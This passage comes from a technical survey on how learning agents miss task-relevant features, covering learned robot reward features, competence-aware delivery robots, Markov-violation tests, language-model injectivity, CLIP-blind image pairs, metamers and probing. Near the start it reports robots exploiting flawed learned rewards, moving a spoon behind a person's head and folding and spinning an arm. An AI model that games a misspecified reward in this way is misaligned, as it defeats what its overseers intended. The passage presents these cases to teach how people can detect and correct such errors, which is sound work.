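| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the person's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low value of the spoon's position minus the mouth's position, instead of a short distance between them. Both values fall as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front, so the test comparisons didn't reveal the error. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, where the learned reward was even higher.

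These networks learned whole rewards, but a feature network also learns from ordered pairs and can make the same mistake. If every trace starts at the laptop and moves left, the gripper's position from left to right will order the states as well as its distance from the laptop does. Testing on randomly held-out pairs would be especially weak, because other pairs from the same trace would remain in the training data. Holding out whole traces is better, preferably ones that leave in a new direction. Bobu and colleagues' 10,000 test states are better still, but scoring them requires the true feature, which nobody has outside an experiment. A teacher could instead judge a few pairs of states from parts of the workspace that no trace reached.

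Moving objects is a more direct test. Each change below separates nearness to the laptop from something that often accompanies it:

| Change | Correct response | What a wrong response suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Move the laptop away from the gripper | The value falls | The network learned a place on the table |
| Move the cup beside the laptop | The value stays the same | It learned the cup or general clutter |
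| Put the gripper the same distance away on the other side | The value stays the same | It learned a direction |
| Bend the arm's elbow but keep the gripper still | The value stays the same | It learned a joint's position |

A feature can pass all of these and still have the wrong shape, which a picture may reveal. Bobu and colleagues displayed the learned feature as colored points throughout the arm's reach, so that a teacher could see where its value was high. After seeing the display, participants tended to be more confident that they had taught well. The researchers didn't ask them to accept or reject any features, so this isn't evidence that a display helps people catch bad ones. People who taught better than average were already more confident before they saw the display.

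The teacher should also watch what the robot does with the feature. Planning a path to maximize the learned reward moves the robot toward the states with the highest reward, where errors do the most damage. In the reaching task, the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. The learned reward scored this behavior 45.0 on average and good reaching 3.4, but the true scores were −42.7 and −5.6. The robot could not have detected this problem from its own reward, but a person watching a simulation would see it at once.

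When the behavior looks wrong, a *saliency map* can help find the reason. It shows how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. For the spinning arm, the map showed that the learned reward rose with the speed of one joint, which the true reward did not directly include. The learned reward also rose as the arm moved farther from the target in one direction. Tien and colleagues found that removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the robot's behavior, just as a shorter list of inputs helped FERL learn the feature for two objects.

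The robot can check the new feature without further help by recalculating β for the original push with the feature included. Bobu and colleagues propose using this check to decide whether to keep a feature, though they haven't tested it. If β is still low, the new feature doesn't explain what the person did, and the robot should ask again. A high β is weaker evidence, because if a cup stands beside the laptop, a feature for distance to the cup may explain the push just as well.

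## Adding a missing variable to a planning model

A reward feature taught by traces changes how a robot scores its plans, but not how it predicts the results of its actions. A planner computes a policy from a set of state variables, a *transition model* that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward or cost.

Suppose a delivery robot often comes to closed doors, half of them too heavy for it to open, and its model has no variable for weight. Trying a door takes 2 minutes if it opens and 10 if the robot has to turn back, while a detour takes 5. The model predicts an average of 6 minutes for trying any closed door, so the robot always takes the detour. If the model included weight, the robot would use the light doors and avoid the heavy ones, for an average of 3.5 minutes. As in the ambulance example, a larger penalty wouldn't solve the problem.

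Adding door weight to the model means changing most of it. If weight has three values, each closed-door state becomes three states, and the robot needs transition probabilities for all of them and a policy that can treat them differently. Its log of earlier attempts may not help, because it records that a door stuck but not how heavy the door was. If the robot saved camera images, a program may be able to use them to add the weights to the log. Otherwise, the old data give only transition probabilities averaged over light and heavy doors.

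### Inconsistent answers from a person

*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) studies missing variables in *competence-aware systems*, robots that learn how much independence a person will allow them in each situation. The robot can act alone, act while a person watches and can override it, get approval before each action, or leave the task to the person. It uses the person's past responses to learn a *feedback profile*, which predicts how the person will respond to an action in a given state.

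The planner uses these predictions. When the robot has to ask for approval first, the probability that it ends up in state s′ is

P(s′) = P(approval) · T(s, a, s′) + P(disapproval) · [s′ = s]

where T is the robot's own transition model and the bracket is 1 if the robot stays where it is and 0 otherwise. Suppose a person lets the robot open light doors but not heavy ones, and the robot registers only that a door is closed. It records about as many approvals as disapprovals and expects to be stuck half the time. With door size in the model, it can predict the answer at almost every door.

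Ramakrishnan and colleagues treated mixed responses of this kind as noise in the labels, whereas competence-aware systems use them to detect the gap. The method assumes that a person responds the same way to the same action in the same situation, apart from a small share ε of random responses. A state is *indiscriminate* if, for at least one action, the feedback profile gives no response a probability above 1 − δ, where δ is larger than ε. (The experiments set δ to 0.95, which would never flag a state under this definition, so the researchers probably mean a required confidence of 0.95.) The search for a feature then works as follows:

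1. The system picks an indiscriminate state in which it has tried the action at least 30 times.
2. It measures how strongly each unused feature correlates with the person's responses there.
3. It retrains the feedback profile with the best candidate included, using 75% of the recorded feedback.
4. It tests the new profile on the other 25% and keeps the feature if the predictions improve by a set margin.

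To test this, the researchers simulated a robot delivering packages on a campus. At first, the robot's only features for obstacles were the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The simulated person also considered visibility at the crosswalk, door size, and whether a door had to be pushed or pulled. This person responded at random 5% of the time. As a distraction, door color matched door size exactly in one building.

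With random destinations, the robot found the missing features and eventually used the right level of autonomy in nearly all states. When it repeated a single delivery, it added no crosswalk feature because it used only one crosswalk, where the visibility never changed.

In a 2021 follow-up, *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich and colleagues made the simulated person also consider pedestrian traffic, which the robot couldn't detect. Over 200 deliveries, the robot added the three features above and the time of day, which partly predicts how many pedestrians are around. It again used the right level of autonomy in nearly all states, compared with roughly 93% for a robot whose features never changed. The difference looks small because most states contain no obstacle. By the end, the robot that added features had begun to level off in its need for feedback, while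 the other kept needing it at a constant rate.

A small physical robot also learned to avoid doors it had to pull. After adding door type to its model, it still tried one more pull door, because it couldn't yet tell whether the type or that particular door was the problem. It then settled on a longer route with only push doors.

In both papers, every candidate feature must already be available to the robot. Its sensors and other sources supply a fixed list, and the method adds unused features from that list to the model. The old data remains usable because the log already contains those features. The researchers prove that no indiscriminate states remain in the long run, but only if the list includes everything the person considers. Otherwise the robot may pick a feature that correlates with the missing one, such as the time of day, which can mislead it wherever the correlation fails.

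The method never revises T. It assumes that T is accurate wherever the robot may act alone, and that the person knows what the robot can do and steps in when it would fail. It also assumes a single supervisor. If two people with different standards oversee the same robot, their responses may look inconsistent even when no feature is missing.

### Advice that mentions something new

Sometimes the variable an agent needs isn't on any list of candidates. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that grows barley and chooses the seeds and fertilizer. One year the crop comes out deformed. A neighboring farmer explains that a fungus spreads in hot weather and that fungicide prevents it. The agent would be unlikely to discover any of this by planting more barley. It must now add a variable (fungus), an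 action (applying fungicide), and the links between these and what it already models.

That paper covers one-off decisions. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, extend the approach to tasks with many steps. Their model is *factored*, meaning that it describes each state as a list of variables and specifies, for each action, which current variables affect the next value of each variable. The expert knows the complete model but not which parts the agent has. Three situations lead to advice:

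| Situation | What the agent asks | What the expert says |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has been doing badly and chose a worse action than it could have | Nothing | A different action would have been better in the last step |
| Two pieces of advice conflict in states that look the same to the agent | Which variable differed between them? | The name of one such variable |
| No function of the known variables fits the rewards so far | Which other variable affects the reward? | The name of one such variable |

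The expert corrects only some mistakes. In the main experiments, it gave advice only if more than 10 steps had passed since its last advice and either the agent's recent returns were more than a tolerance β below the best possible or an attempt had lasted more than 50 steps. If the advice names an action the agent didn't know about, the agent adds that action to its model.

Conflicts arise because the expert refers to "the last step" without describing it. A full description could include dozens of variables the agent doesn't know about. Without one, the agent applies the advice to every state that looks the same to it. Suppose a robot that fetches coffee has no variable for rain. One day the expert says it should have picked up an umbrella before leaving, and another day that it should have left at once. The robot represents both mornings identically, so the advice conflicts. It has found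 a matched pair by itself, and when it asks the expert what differed, the expert answers "rain".

From then on the robot can observe rain, but it can't find out whether it rained before. Innes and Lascarides considered estimating the missing values, which would require repeated passes through the whole history. They also considered using the old data only for models without the new variable, but comparing models on different amounts of data tends to favor the model with less data. They chose to discard the old data and keep the conclusions the agent had drawn from it.

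For example, suppose the robot was 80% sure that getting wet depends on its location and gave 20% to the possibility that it depends on nothing. It passes a share ρ of each probability to a version that also includes rain. With ρ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, the new starting probabilities are

location only: 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

nothing: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

location and rain: 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%

rain only: 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%

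New observations then change these numbers. The robot also leaves its estimates of long-run reward unchanged, in effect assuming that rain makes no difference until experience shows otherwise.

The researchers tested the method in two simulated tasks. The coffee task had 256 combinations of state and action, and the agent started with one of six variables and one of four actions. A factory task had 774,144 combinations, and the agent started with one of 14 variables and four of 14 actions. The agent learned near-optimal behavior in both tasks, faster than a version that started over after each discovery.

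A more tolerant expert revealed less, so with β = 0.5 instead of 0.1, the coffee robot typically never learned that it could pick up an umbrella, because it already did well enough without one. The paper likewise guarantees only that the long-run shortfall will be no larger than β.

The method assumes an expert who is always right and communicates in a formal language. If a real expert gave contradictory advice by mistake, the agent might ask about a difference that doesn't exist. The method also assumes that the agent can observe a variable once it learns the variable's name, but telling a robot about fungus doesn't give it a way to detect fungus.

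### Suggesting a sensor to the designer

Someone has to build the detector for a missing feature, but an agent can help by working out where a new detector would be useful. Keramati and Brunskill (2019), in *Value Driven Representation for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, consider a tutoring program that tracks only which problems a student has solved. Students who have solved the same problem may need different problems next, depending on whether they are frustrated. A designer could add a webcam and a program that recognizes frustration, but would first need a reason to think this would help.

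Their algorithm, *value driven representation*, considers each observation in turn:

1. It supposes that the observation covers two hidden situations with different rewards or different consequences. It alternates between guessing which situation each past visit belonged to and estimating how each situation behaves.
2. It relabels the old data with the most likely sequence of situations.
3. It estimates how well the agent could do if it could tell the two apart, by simulating new attempts from the recorded ones.
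4. It scores the split as the change in the policy multiplied by the estimated gain in reward.

If the best split scores above a threshold, the agent shows it to the designer. The score includes the change in policy as a factor because a split can appear to raise the reward just by making the estimates more accurate, even if the agent would act the same way in both situations. A refined version also divides the gain by its standard deviation across resampled data, which makes a high score less likely to be due to chance.

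This method infers the missing past values and, unlike competence-aware systems, needs no list of candidate features. Keramati and Brunskill tested it on two standard problems. In a maze where several positions looked the same, the agent split one observation and found the optimal policy in fewer attempts than an earlier method. In a task where a car has to get up a hill, the agent started with two observations for a grid of 64 states and learned the optimal policy within 100 attempts, after three splits.

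However, a program acted as the designer, accepting every proposal that scored at least 0.25 and using the true states to carry out the split. Nobody had to look at a group of similar students and realize that frustration set them apart, which may be the hardest part of the designer's job.

### Detecting hidden state from experience

An agent can also look for missing distinctions without asking anyone. McCallum's 1993 paper *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* describes an agent that splits an internal state only when the split helps it predict reward. Chrisman's earlier method split states to predict observations, so it couldn't separate places that look the same but have different rewards. McCallum's later algorithm, U-Tree, builds a tree of distinctions using a statistical test on reward. *Learning to Use Selective Attention and Short-Term Memory in Sequential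 Tasks* demonstrates it on a highway driving task. According to *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* (1994), the main drawback of the early splitting methods, including McCallum's first one, is that they need a very large number of training steps.

Another approach is to test whether a representation has the *Markov property*, which means that the current representation and action predict the next representation and reward as well as the whole history does. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) presents a statistical test of this property. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a violation score from 0 to 1. A random forest first makes predictions from the current observation and action. A linear model then tries to predict the forest's errors from earlier observations,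 and if it succeeds, the history contains information that helps prediction. A high score doesn't identify the cause, because sensor noise and communication delays can also break the Markov property.

*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) compares two estimates of long-run reward. The *Monte Carlo* estimate averages the total reward that followed each observation. The *one-step* estimate adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next observation, which works only if that observation includes everything relevant. The difference between the two estimates is called the *lambda discrepancy*, after the parameter λ that moves between the two methods.

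The example is a T-shaped maze. The first square is blue if the reward is up from the junction at the far end and red if it is down, but the corridor and the junction look the same either way. Suppose the reward is 1, a wrong turn earns nothing, the two colors are equally likely, and the agent goes up two-thirds of the time.

| First square | Monte Carlo estimate | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|
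| Blue | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The one-step estimate uses the value of the corridor, where the color is no longer visible, so it gives both squares the same value. If the agent went up exactly half the time, every number in the table would be 1/2 and the discrepancy would be zero. Allen and colleagues prove that such coincidences are rare, because if any policy has a nonzero discrepancy, almost every policy does. A Markov representation always has a discrepancy of zero.

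In some tasks, the problem can't be detected under any policy. In one, the correct turn depends on whether two colors belong to the same family. Neither color predicts the reward by itself, so both estimates are always zero and never differ. Giving the agent one bit of memory, with random rules for updating it, almost always produced a discrepancy.

Reducing the discrepancy can also teach an agent what to remember. The researchers added this goal to the training of agents with memory in four large tasks, including Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. In all four, the agents learned faster and ended with higher scores than agents that had memory but not the extra goal. This works only when the missing information appeared earlier in the task, as the color does in the maze, because memory can't recover something the sensors never recorded.

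### States the agent recognizes as new

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, analyze an agent that arrives in a state it didn't know existed. Here "unknown unknown" means such a state, not a classifier's confident error. The agent gives the new state the average value of the states it already knows and then learns as usual. The total reward it loses compared with the best policy grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the limit on the average loss per episode about halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

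The proof requires a finite number of states and a fixed set of actions, so it wouldn't cover the discovery of fungicide. It also assumes what the researchers call the *homeland condition*: with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. Finally, every action must have some chance of leading from any state to any other. This makes it very likely that the agent will find every state within the first 100 of 10,000 episodes, but a real robot can't get from any room to any other in one step.

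For missing features, the most important assumption is that the agent recognizes a new state as new. A car that represents a road with an ambulance as a clear road does not detect a new state, so nothing prompts it to expand its model.

### Distinctions that leave no trace

Tests that use only an agent's recorded rewards and observations miss any distinction that affects neither, even if people care about it a lot. Suppose a robot's reward counts only the cups of coffee it delivers, and it has never spilled one. Carrying a cup over a laptop then changes neither its reward nor what it observes next. The laptop's owner would object, but splitting the state wouldn't help predict reward, the history adds no information, and the two value estimates agree.

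Huang proves that a more sophisticated test wouldn't solve this. In the proof, two situations look the same to an agent. In one possible world they require different actions, and in another the same action is right for both. The agent never observes its losses, so if it acts the same way in both worlds, its records will be statistically identical. If the worlds are equally likely, any rule for judging from the record whether the representation is adequate will be wrong half the time, however long the record is.

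More generally, the chance of error is at least

(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the *total variation distance*, is 0 if the records from adequate and inadequate cases follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0.2, even the best rule is wrong 40% of the time. Including losses in the record may help, but the agent also needs a way to estimate what other actions would have cost.

Huang also calculates how much a reliable outside answer is worth. Suppose a wrong judgment about the representation costs r per period for N periods, whichever way it is wrong. The answer is then worth up to

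(N · r / 2) · (1 − TV)

If a wrong judgment costs 3 cents per delivery over 1,000 deliveries, and the record gives no evidence either way, asking the owner is worthwhile if it costs less than $15. The formula assumes that a good alternative policy is ready if the owner says something is missing, so it leaves out the cost of finding the missing variable and adding it to the model.

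## Finding inputs that a learned representation confuses

So far, we have called two states aliased if the agent's features are exactly equal in both. That works for a short list of features such as lane position, speed and the gap ahead. But a neural network's representation is a vector of hundreds or thousands of real numbers, and two different inputs may never produce exactly the same vector. The network can still treat the inputs as practically the same, so we need a test that measures how badly it confuses them.

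### When no two prompts are identical

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that exact aliasing essentially never happens inside a standard language model. Let r(s; W) be the vector that a model with weights W computes at the last word of a prompt s and uses to predict the next word. For any two prompts s and s′ that fit in the model's input,

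s ≠ s′ implies r(s; W) ≠ r(s′; W), with probability 1

A function that never merges two inputs is *injective*. The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the prompts different vectors. Random starting weights therefore have no chance of landing in the zero-volume set, and a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move them into it. Someone could still force a collision by hand, for example by giving two words the same starting vector.

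The researchers also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which took about 5 billion comparisons per test, and found none. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart. Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text from the vectors at every position by trying candidate words until one produces a match. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed all 100 test prompts exactly.

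This result makes the original definition of a missing feature useless for such models. Under that definition, a feature is missing if no function can compute it from φ(s). When φ is injective, some function always can, because a table could list every possible vector next to the correct value. By that standard, a language model could never miss anything in its prompt. But the table would be too large for anyone to build, and the model may not compute anything like it.

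The guarantee doesn't extend to images. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem, but there is reason to expect collisions. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If pixel values could vary continuously, no continuous function could give every picture a different vector of 768 numbers. The same problem arises in a language model if its inputs don't have to be text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a search over arbitrary inputs can find one that is unlike the original but produces a matching output.

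Exact aliasing also occurs when two inputs differ only in a part that never reaches the network. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example from training a reward model for images and text. It compares 22,000 real captions with altered versions, using CLIP, a network trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The captions average 150 words, but CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 43% of pairs the alteration came after that point, so CLIP received the same text for both captions and gave them the same score.

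### Measuring how faint a distinction is

Raw distance is a poor replacement for equality because every network has its own scale. The smallest distance in the last layer was 9.02 for Phi-4-mini and 0.62 for Llama-3.1-8B, but this doesn't mean Phi is better at telling prompts apart. Rounding the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits increased the smallest distance every time, though rounding is unlikely to improve how well a model represents its input.

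Whether a representation confuses two inputs depends on the distance between their vectors compared with the noise. SIPIT, for instance, still recovers the right word if the error in a vector is less than half the distance to the nearest alternative, so at a distance of 0.62 it would tolerate any error below 0.31.

For a feature such as the presence of an ambulance, the noise includes everything else that varies between road scenes. Suppose the ambulance shifts one number in the vector by δ on average, and that number varies with standard deviation σ for other reasons. If the variation follows a bell curve and half of the scenes contain an ambulance, the best cutoff classifies them with these accuracies:

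| δ/σ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 98% |

At a ratio of 0.1, the two kinds of scene are not aliased, but a decision based on that number alone would be little better than chance. But weak signals can add up. If 1,600 numbers each have a ratio of 0.1 and vary independently, the right weighted sum has a ratio of 0.1 × √1,600 = 4.

Researchers train a probe to find such a sum. The probe has to be simple, because one with unlimited capacity could learn the enormous table and so recover every feature from any injective representation. A common choice is a *linear probe*, which is a weighted sum with a cutoff. If it classifies new examples correctly, the distinction is easy to extract, and later parts of the network could use it with little extra computation.

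The last test is whether the distinction changes the network's behavior. One can change only the relevant detail of the input, or replace the internal vectors from one scene with those from another, and compare the outputs.

### Pairs that one encoder merges and another separates

These tests need inputs that the network might confuse. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found some by comparing two *encoders*, the components that turn images into vectors. One was CLIP, which many vision-language models used. The other was DINOv2, which learned from images without text and tends to capture more visual detail.

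Tong and colleagues searched two large image collections for pairs of images with a *cosine similarity* above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the vectors for each pair are less than about 18 degrees apart in CLIP and more than about 53 degrees apart in DINOv2. They call these *CLIP-blind pairs*. A person then identified the difference between the images in each pair and wrote a question about it, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

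The resulting benchmark, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. In the original tests, every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25% on pairs, the rate expected from guessing, and GPT-4V was more than 50 percentage points behind people. (The human figure counts single questions. If people's errors were independent, they would get about 92% of pairs right.)

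A pair score below the guessing rate suggests that the model can't tell the paired images apart. Such a model gives the same answer for both images, like the car that must treat a clear road and a road with an ambulance alike. It gets one answer right and one wrong every time, so it scores 50% on questions and 0% on pairs.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested larger versions of CLIP on 15 pairs per pattern. Scaling up clearly helped with only two patterns, color and the state of an object. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP, tended to fail on the same patterns as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. However, *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that results for individual patterns are unreliable, because with only 15 pairs, a single pair changes the score by 6.67 points.

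The method finds only the confusions that the second encoder avoids. If neither encoder represents whether a cup has a lid, pairs of cups that differ only in the lid will not pass the two thresholds. The method also finds differences that don't matter, so a person has to inspect the pairs. *SafetyPairs* (2025) instead starts from a distinction that matters, using image generation to produce pairs that differ in a safety-critical feature. CLIP's vectors were more similar for these pairs than for the closest pairs in an existing safety dataset, and a safety filter built on LLaVA-1.5 misclassified the images more often when their vectors were more similar.

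### How newer models do

Models have improved a lot on MMVP. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (Park, Jung and Kang, 2026) reports that GPT-5 answered 87.7% of the questions and 77.3% of the pairs correctly. OpenAI has released several models since then.

Their two percentages also reveal how many pairs a model got half right, which helps to separate confusion from ordinary mistakes. The first two rows below show what we would expect from pure guessing and from complete confusion, and the others follow from the published scores:

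| Model | Both right | One right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 37.5 | 75 | 37.5 |
| Same answer for both images | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 116 | 31 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71 | 69 | 10 |
| LVR-7B | 67 | 79 | 4 |
| LVR-7B, restricted | 1 | 148 | 1 |

LVR-7B reasons partly through internal vectors instead of words. In the restricted version, Park and colleagues removed every other route by which the image could influence the answer. The model then behaved almost exactly as if the two images in each pair were identical. If GPT-5 made mistakes independently at its overall error rate, it would get about 32 pairs half right, so the 31 pairs it did get half right could be confusions, ordinary mistakes or a mixture.

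Other tests still find weaknesses. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked students in an AI course for questions that were easy for people but that leading chatbots failed in October 2025. On the questions with images, the later models Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored about 67% and 59%, and no model exceeded 60% at counting objects in images. These scores are weak evidence of how models perform on ordinary images, because the researchers kept only questions that were hard for models, and only about 43 of the 235 combined an image with a written answer. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a much larger test of visual perception, with 2,876 questions.

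A model can also score well on familiar images without detecting the detail in question. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tests models on classic visual illusions and on altered versions in which the correct answer changes. Many models gave the same answer to both, possibly because the usual answer was common in their training text. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) changes the image halfway through a model's reasoning and then prompts the model to look again. The image pairs have an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, but people can reliably tell the two images apart.

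### Synthesizing inputs with matching activations

Searching a collection finds only confusions between images that someone has already taken. The alternative is to construct an input that the network can't distinguish from a given one, then ask people about it. Vision scientists call physically different stimuli *metamers* if they look the same to an observer. A mixture of red and green light, for example, can look like pure yellow. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced metamers for neural networks:

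1. They gave a network a natural image and recorded its activations at one stage.
2. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to bring the activations at that stage closer to the recorded ones. The network's weights stayed fixed.
3. They kept the result only if the match was far better than for random pairs of natural images and the network assigned it the same category as the original.
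4. They asked people which of 16 categories the image belonged to.

The first experiment used five image classifiers and 22 people, and a second used five more classifiers trained on larger datasets. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. People recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and by the final stage they did little better than the guessing rate of 6.25%. Many of these images looked like noise to people, although the network recognized them as well as it did the originals. Results were similar for two speech-recognition networks, when 20 people tried to identify a word from 793 possibilities.

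Feather and colleagues asked only whether people would put the metamer in the same category as the original photo. People could easily tell a noisy image from the photo, but the researchers didn't count that as a failure, because a network that classifies objects may reasonably ignore differences within a category. For an agent, the equivalent question is whether a person would want it to act the same way in two situations that its representation confuses.

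The stage at which people stop recognizing metamers indicates where the network discards information that people use. The numerical match is only approximate, so the loss of information is again a matter of degree.

Most of the discarded distinctions were specific to one network. Like people, other networks usually failed to recognize the late-stage metamers, and the ones they did recognize tended to be those people recognized. A designer could therefore save effort by testing metamers on other networks first and showing people only a sample. Training a network to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input made its metamers more recognizable, but never as recognizable as natural images. *MAME* describes a newer metamer search that uses people's perceptual feedback.

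Metamers are weak evidence about the errors an agent will make in practice, because it will probably never encounter an image that looks like static. CLIP-blind pairs, by contrast, consist of real images. A network can also pass the metamer test without having learned anything about what images contain. For example, a network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because its only metamers would be the original images.

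### Lost or merely unused

When a model confuses two images, the encoder may have lost the difference, or the rest of the model may have failed to use it. Tong and colleagues attributed the confusion to the encoder, but Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hidden in plain sight* that the language model is often responsible.

They used four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, each connected to the same language model by a *projector*, a small component that converts image vectors into a form the language model accepts. The encoders' weights had stayed fixed while the projector learned, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the other parts. For each task, they compared the full model's answers with a direct readout of the encoder's vectors.

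In the matching tasks, for example, one image has a marked point and another has four candidates. The readout picked the candidate whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point, with no training at all. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, needed a trained component. The researchers also gave the full model a blank image to see how well it did without looking. These are the results for DINOv2:

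| Task | Guessing | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match parts of similar objects | 25% | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match points in the same scene | 25% | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts by function | 25% | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Judge depth | 50% | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 50% | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the different 3D object | 25–33% | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

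The encoder contained the information, but the full model did about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The same readouts generally still worked in the projector and the language model's layers, so the information was not lost on the way. In a few tasks, it declined sharply in the last layer, where the model turns to producing words.

Fu and colleagues first tuned the prompts by learning up to 10 extra input vectors per task from 1,000 examples, but accuracy rose only slightly. They then retrained the encoder, the projector or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, adjusting the same number of weights each time. Retraining the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also reduced the model's bias toward particular answer letters. In the first task in the table, the total variation distance between the distributions of the model's answers and the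 correct answers fell from 0.34 to 0.08.

Several other papers reach a similar conclusion. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found that the encoder and projector kept most of the information and that performance dropped when the language model produced its response. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) improved accuracy in four model families without training, by masking the image to highlight the regions the models' deep layers had picked out. According to *DepthLM*, training with text answers and sparse labels is enough to give a vision-language model expert-level depth estimation without changing its architecture.

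The language model isn't always the weak part. *Blinded by Language* reports that full models were 10 to 15% less accurate than their own encoders at recognizing objects, partly because of formatting errors in their written answers, but considerably better at counting and at relations between objects. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, by Takishita, Gala and colleagues, reports that in three models built on CLIP, the language model can make up for weak visual features.

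Both explanations of the failures may be right for different images. Tong and colleagues chose their pairs because CLIP's vectors were nearly the same, while Fu and colleagues used general tests of vision. The search for CLIP-blind pairs compares one summary vector per image, but a language model typically receives a vector for each small patch of the image. Two images can have similar summary vectors even if a few patches differ clearly, so a high similarity score doesn't prove that the encoder has lost the difference.

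### What probes leave open

A probe can score well even when the representation lacks the feature. If a vector contains 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can fit any labels, even random ones, on almost any set of up to 4,097 examples. The probe should therefore be tested on new examples, and a second probe trained on shuffled labels shows how much accuracy comes from chance. Even then, the probe may have learned to detect something that often appears with the feature. If most ambulances in the data are near a hospital, a probe for ambulances may detect hospitals. Testing it on matched scenes that differ only in whether an ambulance is present would reveal this.

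Success also doesn't prove that the network uses the information. Park and colleagues tested several models designed to reason about images through special internal vectors. They replaced those vectors with noise or with vectors from a blank image or a different example. The accuracy of one model, UniVLR, never changed by more than half a percentage point, because the image could still influence the answer by other routes.

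The position of a probe matters for the same reason. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Park and colleagues took pairs of images with the same question but different answers and swapped the image vectors at each layer. The image vectors' influence on the answer began a sustained decline after layer 20. By then, the vectors for the question's words carried almost all the information needed to answer. With those vectors alone, the rest of the model was 75.4% accurate, compared with 75.9% when it also had the image vectors. A probe on the image vectors in a later layer could therefore succeed by reading information that no longer has much effect on the answer.

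A failed probe proves even less, because the probe may be too simple, may have been trained on too few examples, or may have read the wrong layer. A weighted sum, for instance, can't represent an alarm that sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. Fu and colleagues point out that a language model could use visual information that their readouts fail to extract. In a pure language model, the injectivity theorem implies that a failed probe shows only that this probe couldn't extract the information about the prompt, not that the information is gone.

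Information can also be present in a form that the next component can't use. Park and colleagues ran the question through Qwen2.5-VL-7B without an image, then added the raw image features to the result and passed both to the model's upper layers. Accuracy was 35.6%, the same as without the image features.

For these reasons, it is best to combine probes with swaps. Suppose a car with a learned representation drives past ambulances, and its designer has pairs of scenes that differ only in whether an ambulance is present:

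| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| The camera images don't differ | The sensors don't record the ambulance |
| The images differ, but probes fail from the encoder onward | The encoder loses the difference or makes it very faint |
| A probe works on the encoder but fails on later layers | A later component loses it |
| Probes work throughout, but swapping the vectors doesn't change the action | The network doesn't use the difference |
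| Swapping changes the action, but the car still doesn't pull over | The network has learned the wrong response |

The same procedure works for a reward model, with the score in place of the action. For a robot built from a vision-language model, the designer should run the probes on the version that controls the robot, because training a model to produce movements changes its weights and may make a distinction harder to read than it was in the original.

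## Repairing a learned representation with human feedback

When a neural network confuses two situations, its designer has to train it further with some signal from people, because its vectors are learned and there is no list of features to add to. The signal is usually task labels, which train the network to do the task but only indirectly to tell situations apart. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead ask people which behaviors are alike.

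### Which two are most alike?

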